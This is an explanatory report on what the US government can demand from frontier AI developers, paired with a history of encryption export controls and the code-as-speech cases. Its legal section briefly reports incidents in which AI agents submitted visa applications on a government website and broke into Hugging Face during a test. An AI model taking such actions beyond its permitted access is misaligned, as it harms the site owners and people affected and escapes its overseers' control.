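# What the US government can demand from frontier AI developers: legal powers, information requests and executive pressure

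## What the government can compel and what it can only request

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers to show the federal government what their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can do. Federal officials still want this information, so they rely on older laws about defence production, exports and consumer protection, on voluntary agreements with companies, and quite often on executive pressure. Executive pressure means using a threat or inducement, such as a contract, a licence, bad publicity or the prospect of new rules, to get a company to do something that no one can simply order it to do. The government had the same difficulty with earlier technologies, when federal agencies tried to restrain cryptography research in the 1970s and when the Justice Department went to court in 2016 to make Apple help unlock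 a phone.

The newest arrangements are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, though it leaves room for later regulation. New binding powers exist only as proposals. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed three serious bills in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so officials' existing powers will matter for some time.

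### What officials want to see

Most requests start with the results of capability tests, such as how well a model finds flaws in software or how far it helps someone who is trying to make a pathogen. Officials also ask about safeguards, the technical and organisational measures that should prevent a model's misuse or theft and keep it within its instructions, and about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Separate questions cover the security of the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or its safeguards. Officials also request incident records, such as logs of what an AI agent did when it strayed onto someone else's website. They may also want access to the model so that government staff can run their own tests. Access is harder to provide than documents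 because it takes computing capacity and engineers' time, and often a version of the model with some safeguards switched off.

Most of this information exists only inside the company. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations complained to Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own safety commitments. The signatories were arguing for mandatory standards, so they had reason to present the gap as wide. They conceded that voluntary agreements had brought some visibility, but objected that it extends only as far as the companies allow.

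### Five ways to obtain it

The simplest way for the government to get something from a developer is to ask, by letter or telephone, and let the company decide. Some requests are worded as orders. In October 2026, after Anthropic reported that its agents had submitted visa applications on a State Department website, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report and fix such behaviour at once. The Force is a White House task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the firms. The task force declared that notification was "not optional", but it named no penalty for a company that reported late or did nothing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. On 17 October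 Clayton was still explaining why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, so reporting was not yet a duty. Unless officials can point to a statute behind it, the October statement was a request, despite its wording.

The government can also require information as a condition of a contract or licence that a company wants. Pesticide makers, for example, have for decades had to submit test data to register a product before selling it. No federal law requires a comparable licence to release an AI model. The MONITOR Act would create one, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. For now, the government more often uses contracts, because it is a customer of several frontier developers.

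A standing duty to report applies to every company that meets set criteria, without a specific request from the government. The Biden administration imposed one on developers of large models under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information about industry. Boak (2024) reported the start of that scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The scope of a standing duty depends largely on its definitions. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill still in committee, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors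 introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered it.

Compulsory process is a legal demand for information, such as a subpoena, that a court can enforce. Each demand goes to a particular company and covers particular matters. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. They covered safety incidents, protective measures, marketing material and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that they were subpoenas over harm to consumers. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas.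 Democrats, who take over both chambers in January 2027, have promised many, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

An order to act requires a company to do something or stop doing it. The main AI example is the Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 2026 on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a directive forbids sending a named item to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. On its face, it doesn't require the company to give the government any information, but officials know that a company that wants an order lifted has a strong reason to explain itself.

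### The authorities compared

The authorities below are those that federal officials have used or threatened to use in the main disputes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industry surveys. CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, is the department's small centre for testing AI models under agreements with their developers.

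| Authority | Holder | What it reaches | Penalty | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control law | BIS; State Department for military items | Transfer of listed technology to foreigners | Fines, prison, loss of export rights | Narrow; mainly constitutional claims |
| Foreign-intelligence directives | Attorney General and intelligence director | Foreign targets' messages at a provider | Contempt | Special surveillance court |
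| All Writs Act | Federal courts, on a government application | Help with carrying out a court order | Contempt | Objection to the judge, then appeal |
| DPA section 705 | President; BIS by delegation | Information about industry for defence | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Federal court |
| DPA priority orders | President; departments by delegation | Defence orders ahead of other work | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Federal court |
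| Supply-chain-risk designation | Pentagon and other agencies | A supplier's place in federal contracts | Exclusion from contracts | Federal court, within statutory limits |
| Testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 | CAISI and partner agencies | Model access before release | None | Nothing to enforce |
| FTC section 6(b) order | FTC | Sworn written answers about a business | Daily, after 30 days' grace | Petition to the FTC, then federal court |
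| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC | Evidence of possible violations | Contempt, once a court orders compliance | Petition to the FTC, then federal court |
| Congressional subpoena | House and Senate committees | Evidence on matters open to legislation | Contempt of Congress | Mostly at the enforcement stage |
| White House Accord | White House | Internal controls and outside audits | None | Nothing to enforce |
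| October 2026 incident notice | Super Intelligence Force | Reports of AI incidents | None named | Unclear |

Statutory penalties are a poor guide to the pressure a company feels. The DPA's $10,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer, although a prison sentence for an executive is not. Exclusion from federal contracts involves no fine but can cost a company far more.

### An agency needs a statute

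The first limit on these powers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, a strike threatened to close the steel industry, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. The Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had declined to grant such a power when it debated labour law in 1947.

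Lawyers now rely at least as much on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by Congress's position on them. A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the distribution of power is uncertain. When he acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb" (quoted in Open Casebook), because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has over the matter.

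If officials can cite a statute such as the DPA for an order to hand over AI test results, the dispute is over whether the statute covers the order. If they cannot, the order probably falls in the twilight zone. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none, which is weaker evidence of its will than its refusal in 1947. A vote to remove a licensing power from a bill would hurt the government's case more. Hashim and colleagues may also be right that the administration already runs something close to an approval system. If so, companies are complying with a system that Congress never enacted, and no court will review it until one of them stops complying.

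*Youngstown* concerned a command. It leaves officials free to ask for whatever they like.

### How far a demand for records can go

Once a statute gives an agency power to demand information, judges give the agency wide latitude. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, also written by Jackson. The FTC had won a decree against a group of salt producers over their trade practices, and later ordered them to file further reports on how they were complying. Two of them refused, arguing that the Commission had no power to issue the order, not that the order was too broad.

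The Court sided with the Commission. It compared an agency's power to investigate with that of a grand jury, which can look into a matter on mere suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or because it wants assurance that no one is. It then set out the test that courts still use. A demand is good if

1. the inquiry is within the agency's authority,
2. the demand is not too indefinite, and
3. the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

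The Court thought even a demand that came from "nothing more than official curiosity" could be valid, because agencies may satisfy themselves that corporate conduct is lawful. An agency also doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused, though the justices said a long-dormant power may deserve close scrutiny. This matters for AI because agencies keep invoking statutes that predate the technology.

Companies have few constitutional defences against demands for their records. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court read its earlier cases to mean that the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect a corporation or its officers from having to produce corporate records. The Fourth Amendment, if it applies at all, guards only against demands that are too vague or too broad.

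There are still two practical limits. A company that thinks a demand is excessive must first ask the agency to narrow it, which the salt producers had never done. The Court also accepted that the power to require reports has limits. One company warned that the Commission might next require car makers to file cars along with their reports, and the justices replied that the limits would stop it "considerably short" of that. A table of test scores plainly belongs in a report, but a copy of a model's weights seems closer to the car. No court appears to have ruled on whether an agency can demand weights as part of a report. An agency that can also demand physical or electronic items would have a stronger argument.

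### Disclosure as speech

A company may also object that the government is forcing it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this. States may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome, which is an easy test for the government to pass. The full federal appeals court in Washington later extended the test beyond preventing deception, applying it to country-of-origin labels on meat (*American Meat Institute v. USDA*, 2014).

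*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, or *NIFLA* (2018), made it harder for governments to compel disclosures. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state programmes that included it. The Court held by five votes to four that the rule probably violated the First Amendment. The *Zauderer* test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to post a notice saying that they had no licence. That rule failed even the *Zauderer* test because California had not shown a real problem that would justify the burden.

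Both cases were about statements to the public. Whether the same doctrine covers reports to a regulator is less settled. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California rule that made online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public. The judges objected that companies had to form and express opinions on a contested subject. A developer could say the same of an order to write an essay on whether its model threatens humanity. It would have much less to say against an order for the scores from a test that it has already run. If every factual report to an agency were suspect, securities filings and drug-trial data would be too, and courts have shown no appetite for that. (Whether computer code itself counts as speech is a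 separate fight, which began with encryption software.)

### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment also limits officials' use of threats. In the early 1960s, a Rhode Island commission pressed distributors not to carry books it found objectionable, according to MTSU's page on the later litigation. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court found coercion because the distributor reasonably understood the commission to be threatening action against it.

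In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to Maria Vullo, who had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, she told Lloyd's executives in February 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters urging insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA. Three insurance firms later signed consent decrees, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

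The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but she may not use her office to punish or suppress its speech, directly or through the companies that deal with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes efforts to "convince" from efforts to "coerce". To tell them apart, courts consider the official's authority, what she said and how the recipient reacted. An inducement can be as coercive as a threat. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not excuse Vullo's alleged coercion.

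The doctrine helps AI developers because it applies even when officials lack formal power, so it could cover coercion by a White House task force with no statute behind it. But it protects only speech. If an official threatens a cloud provider to punish a developer for criticising the president's AI policy, the case closely resembles *Vullo*. If the official instead threatens to cancel a contract unless the developer reports its incidents, it is hard to see whose speech the government is suppressing, and the developer would need some other ground for a challenge. Even a developer that wins may not receive damages. In 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

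### What happens to trade secrets

Developers often resist disclosure because they fear that test methods or security details will leak to rivals. Two federal statutes give some protection to information the government holds, though neither keeps it from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal such material without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. A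 company that learns of a planned release can sue the agency to stop it.

How much a promise of secrecy is worth came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticide registrations. It argued that the Environmental Protection Agency would be taking its property if the agency published the data or used them to assess rivals' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch:

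- Before October 1972 the pesticide statute made no promise about such data. The Trade Secrets Act was no guarantee of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the statute let companies mark data as secret and guaranteed protection. Disclosure of that material could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the statute openly provided for disclosure. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway in exchange for registration, so it again had no claim.

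Even for the middle period, the remedy was compensation afterwards, and the Court held that the trial judge had been wrong to block the programme. A developer's lawyers will therefore get the promise in writing before handing over the files.

### One question in three forms

Suppose an agency wants a developer's unpublished results from a test of biological risk. In the test, volunteers tried to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, some with the developer's model and others with only a search engine, and the developer measured how much further the model users got. The developer has published a summary but withheld the rest, partly because the details might help an attacker.

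If CAISI asks for results by letter, the developer can refuse, send only part of them or offer to show them in a locked room, because no court can enforce the letter. But knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on a material point is a crime, even when the answer was optional. Since no law compels the disclosure, the two sides set any confidentiality terms in writing. A developer that sends the file without such terms is still protected by FOIA Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, but its property claim resembles the one Monsanto lost over data submitted before 1972.

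If the Pentagon puts the same question into a contract for use of the model, the developer can still refuse to sign. Once it signs, withholding the results is a breach, and the government can stop paying or end the contract. The wording settles most open questions, such as which models count, how soon results are due and who may read them. Courts place some limits on the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to let the government use funding conditions to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. A clause about the safety of the product the Pentagon is buying is very different from such a condition.

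The developer cannot freely refuse an FTC subpoena, but it can negotiate with the staff and petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand. If it still refuses, the Commission has to go to federal court, where the judge applies *Morton Salt*. The main dispute would probably be over the FTC's authority, since the agency protects consumers and has no general mandate covering biological weapons. If the developer had advertised its model as safe against such misuse, the test results would bear directly on whether the advertising was true. Without such a claim the connection is weaker, though *Morton Salt* requires only reasonable relevance. A demand for the results of named tests on a named model is definite enough, but one for everything the company has ever written about biology would likely be challenged. The developer can ask for careful handling of secret material, but can seldom withhold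 it on the grounds of secrecy.

All of this assumes that the developer ran the test. A subpoena for records cannot obtain results that do not exist, but a contract can require the developer to run the test or let government staff run it.

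## Encryption controls, 1976 to 2000

Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published their paper. *New Directions in Cryptography* proposed giving each user two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret. Diffie and Hellman had seen no classified material, but according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified".

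The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or realise how weak their existing ones were. It also feared that academics might discover principles behind American codes. Wallerstein (1982) explained in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing machines to last until 2030. A single published discovery could shorten the life of equipment already in use.

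No statute allowed US officials to ban Americans from studying encryption or using it within the country. Between 1976 and 2000, officials tried to control it through arms-export rules, patents, research grants and government purchasing.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports, which covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Meyer read the rules to mean that publishing a paper foreigners could buy was an arms export. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee later concluded that he had written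 on his own initiative.

The IEEE was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University that October, with papers by Hellman and his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz thought they could lawfully publish, but said that Stanford could only defend Hellman in court, not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The students wanted to present their own work, but after talking to their families they let Hellman speak while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government prosecuted no one.

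According to a later Justice Department memorandum, the department's Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser in May 1978 that ITAR's ban on disclosing privately developed cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A prior restraint requires people to get official permission before they speak, and American courts are especially hostile to it. Lawyers at the NSA and the Pentagon disagreed with the opinion, and the Justice Department did not publish it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that a subcommittee made it public in February 1980. Until then, researchers weighing the risk of prosecution did not know that the government's own lawyers had found the rule invalid.

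### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials stronger legal authority. A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. Under the Act, Patent Office staff screen applications and show those on sensitive subjects to the defence agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. Anyone who wilfully breaks it risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both.

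Most secrecy orders cover the government's own work. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them for applications that already carried classification markings. Applicants can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

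George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device, and a university foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. A secrecy order followed in April 1978, at the NSA's request. The foundation's patent counsel sent a copy of the order form to a colleague (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The order barred its recipients from disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it. They also had to warn Americans who had seen the material about the penalties. If a foreigner had seen it, they had to report that person's name to the Patent Office and say nothing to the person. Davida could not easily comply, because the department secretary might have mailed his technical report to anyone who asked for it.

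His chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material was already public. A similar order covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors in Seattle planned to sell. Inman had approved this order himself after his staff split over whether the device was a threat. He said that in doubtful cases the agency should err on the side of national security. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, also after public protest.

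The NSA then began requiring a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Other agencies continued to use the Act heavily, and the Federation of American Scientists (2014) counted 5,520 orders in effect across the government in September 2014. But the Act left a large gap in control over research, because it applied only to people who sought patents. Inman said that the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had published in a journal without seeking a patent.

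### Research grants and voluntary review

The NSA also took an interest in research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had looked into a similar claim in 1975 and found no statute to support it. NSF staff agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. One of the visitors said they would have to get a law passed.

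In August 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF) told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December, on the condition that he submit potentially classifiable results to officials and delay publication for up to 60 days during their review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a grant for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different clause. These terms applied only to those who accepted the grants, just as the conditions the Pentagon can now put in its contracts apply only to AI developers that accept them.

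Inman wanted broader authority, like that in the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The NSA history says his proposed bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom. Inman therefore asked universities to cooperate voluntarily. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. None sought a security clearance for the work, so they had to take the alleged danger largely on trust.

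The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary trial. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
2. The agency returned each paper promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explained them as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
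4. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

Davida dissented, arguing that no one could reliably separate basic research from its applications and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through, because a journal was considering each manuscript while the NSA reviewed it.

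Review was manageable partly because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. As computers spread, more people had reasons to work on encryption, and many of them had no obligations to the NSA. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of encryption grew.

An incident from 1989 suggests how officials could apply pressure outside the agreed procedure. Xerox refused to let its employee Merkle submit a paper to a journal, and the programmer John Gilmore then posted it online. Gilmore wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989) that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox if the company published the paper. He was passing on what he had heard, so the threat is unconfirmed.

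### Encryption as a munition

Export licensing was much more effective than review of papers. The State Department treated most encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The NSA advised on applications, which let it examine products that companies were not otherwise required to show it. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on faster review for mass-market programs that used keys of up to 40 bits.

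An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, about 300 million billion billion times as many.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second. It was designed for one 56-bit cipher.

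| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, an attacker will find the key halfway through the search. The machine took 56 hours to win a public codebreaking contest. By then, ordinary computers could also break export-grade keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez spent eight days using idle workstations to recover a 40-bit key from a test message encrypted with Netscape's export browser. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used about 250 computers to win a 40-bit contest in three and a half hours.

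The 56-bit cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the government had adopted in the 1970s for its unclassified data. Banks used it widely. The NSA's role in setting the key length was controversial from the start. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that his agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Documents declassified later, which Corrigan-Gibbs describes, show that the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56.

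Export rules also let officials influence products sold in the United States without asking Congress for a domestic rule. A company could sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, as Netscape did, but two versions cost more to develop and support, so many firms shipped weak encryption everywhere or left it out.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a chip designed by the NSA to give devices such as telephones stronger encryption while keeping police access. It encrypted calls with an 80-bit key and a classified cipher, Skipjack. The government would hold a copy of each chip's own key in escrow, split into two halves that were useless separately. The Commerce Department's standards institute would hold one half and the Treasury the other.

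At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to confirm that the block was valid. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would read the serial number, get the two halves of the chip's key from the escrow agents and combine them to decrypt the key for the call.

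Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this using a prototype card with the same escrow system. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed random blocks to his own device until it accepted one, then send that block in place of the real one. The other party's device would accept it, but investigators would find nothing in the block that led to the key. The search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too long for most telephone calls but less of a problem for e-mail. The flaw did not let outsiders read anyone's messages, but it let users encrypt with the government's cipher without giving the government access, the one feature that distinguished Clipper from its competitors.

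Companies had objected well before Blaze published. Foreign customers had little reason to buy equipment whose keys were held by two American agencies. Outside experts could not examine a classified cipher, and manufacturers had to pay for tamper-resistant chips when ordinary software could encrypt data for almost nothing. The scheme was voluntary and other encryption remained legal, so buyers could choose something else. To encourage adoption, the administration ordered thousands of Clipper telephones from AT&T and promised easier export licences for escrowed products, but hardly anyone else bought the telephones.

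Officials still sought access to keys and tied it more closely to exports. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules, the branch of law behind the June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. For two years, a company could export 56-bit products if it committed to building "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. At the end of 1998, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had shown that 56-bit encryption was too weak, the department dropped that condition for 56-bit products.

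The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) urged the government to ease the controls. Unlike the members of the 1980 study group, most members of the report's committee held security clearances. They concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, and that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm.

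### Code as speech

Under these rules, exporting a program on a disk could require a licence even when exporting it on paper did not. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) of several ciphers. But in 1994 it told the engineer Phil Karn that he needed a licence to export a disk with the same code. The government argued that a disk could be used to encrypt messages almost at once, whereas a reader would first have to type in the code from the book. Davida had told Congress in 1980 that computer science offered no firm line between a theory and a machine that used it.

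Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Federal trial judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about the new rules.

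In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in May 1999, by two votes to one, that officials could not make cryptographers apply for permission to publish encryption source code unless the process had strict safeguards. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The Commerce Department's rules let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered applicants no review in court. The majority limited its ruling to encryption source code and left open whether other software was expressive. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for running a machine.

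The government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. On 30 September 1999 the court granted the request and withdrew the opinion, so lawyers could no longer cite it as precedent. The larger panel never decided the case. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. A judge there dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

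Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce Department officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but needed one to export the programs in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that the code was mainly functional. The federal appeals court for the region reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming.

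The decision in *Junger* still stands, unlike the panel opinion in *Bernstein*, but it was a limited victory. The judges left the licensing rules in place and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new regulations. They also said that courts must weigh what the code does, so a sufficiently strong government interest, such as national security, could justify restrictions. An AI developer could cite *Junger* to argue that publishing source code is speech, but the argument would be harder to make for a model's weights, because hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea.

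The White House had announced the rule change on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion. The litigation was one reason, but officials were also losing the commercial argument. More than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. A study led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers could often buy elsewhere when American companies could not supply them.

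Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to most non-government customers after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone who put source code on the internet for free use only had to notify the Commerce Department. The government still banned exports to a handful of embargoed countries and still examined commercial products in the technical reviews, but it stopped trying to limit the strength of encryption in ordinary use.

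### Time gained and security lost

The argument that the controls worked is that they delayed the spread of encryption. Encryption did not become routine in most communications in the 1980s or 1990s, so intelligence agencies could keep reading traffic that stronger products would have hidden. Companies' reluctance to maintain two versions of their products probably lengthened the delay. Only classified records could show how much intelligence this produced, and part of the delay had other causes. Inman recalled that strong systems came on the market but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." He was describing the years after the first disputes. By the mid-1990s online commerce had created demand, so the case for the controls is stronger for that later period, although foreign suppliers were by then weakening their effect.

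The damage to ordinary security is easier to document because some of it surfaced 15 years after the rules changed. Web browsers and servers in the 1990s had to support export-grade encryption so that American and foreign users could connect to the same sites, and many servers still accepted it in 2015. That March, *A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, described FREAK, an attack that exploited this remaining support. The attacker sits between a browser and a website and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak 512-bit RSA key, and a faulty browser accepts it even though it never requested one. (RSA keys are longer than the keys in the table because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key.) Researchers could factor such a key in hours for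 about $100 of rented computing. At first, more than a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted export-grade encryption, and the NSA's own public website was vulnerable too.

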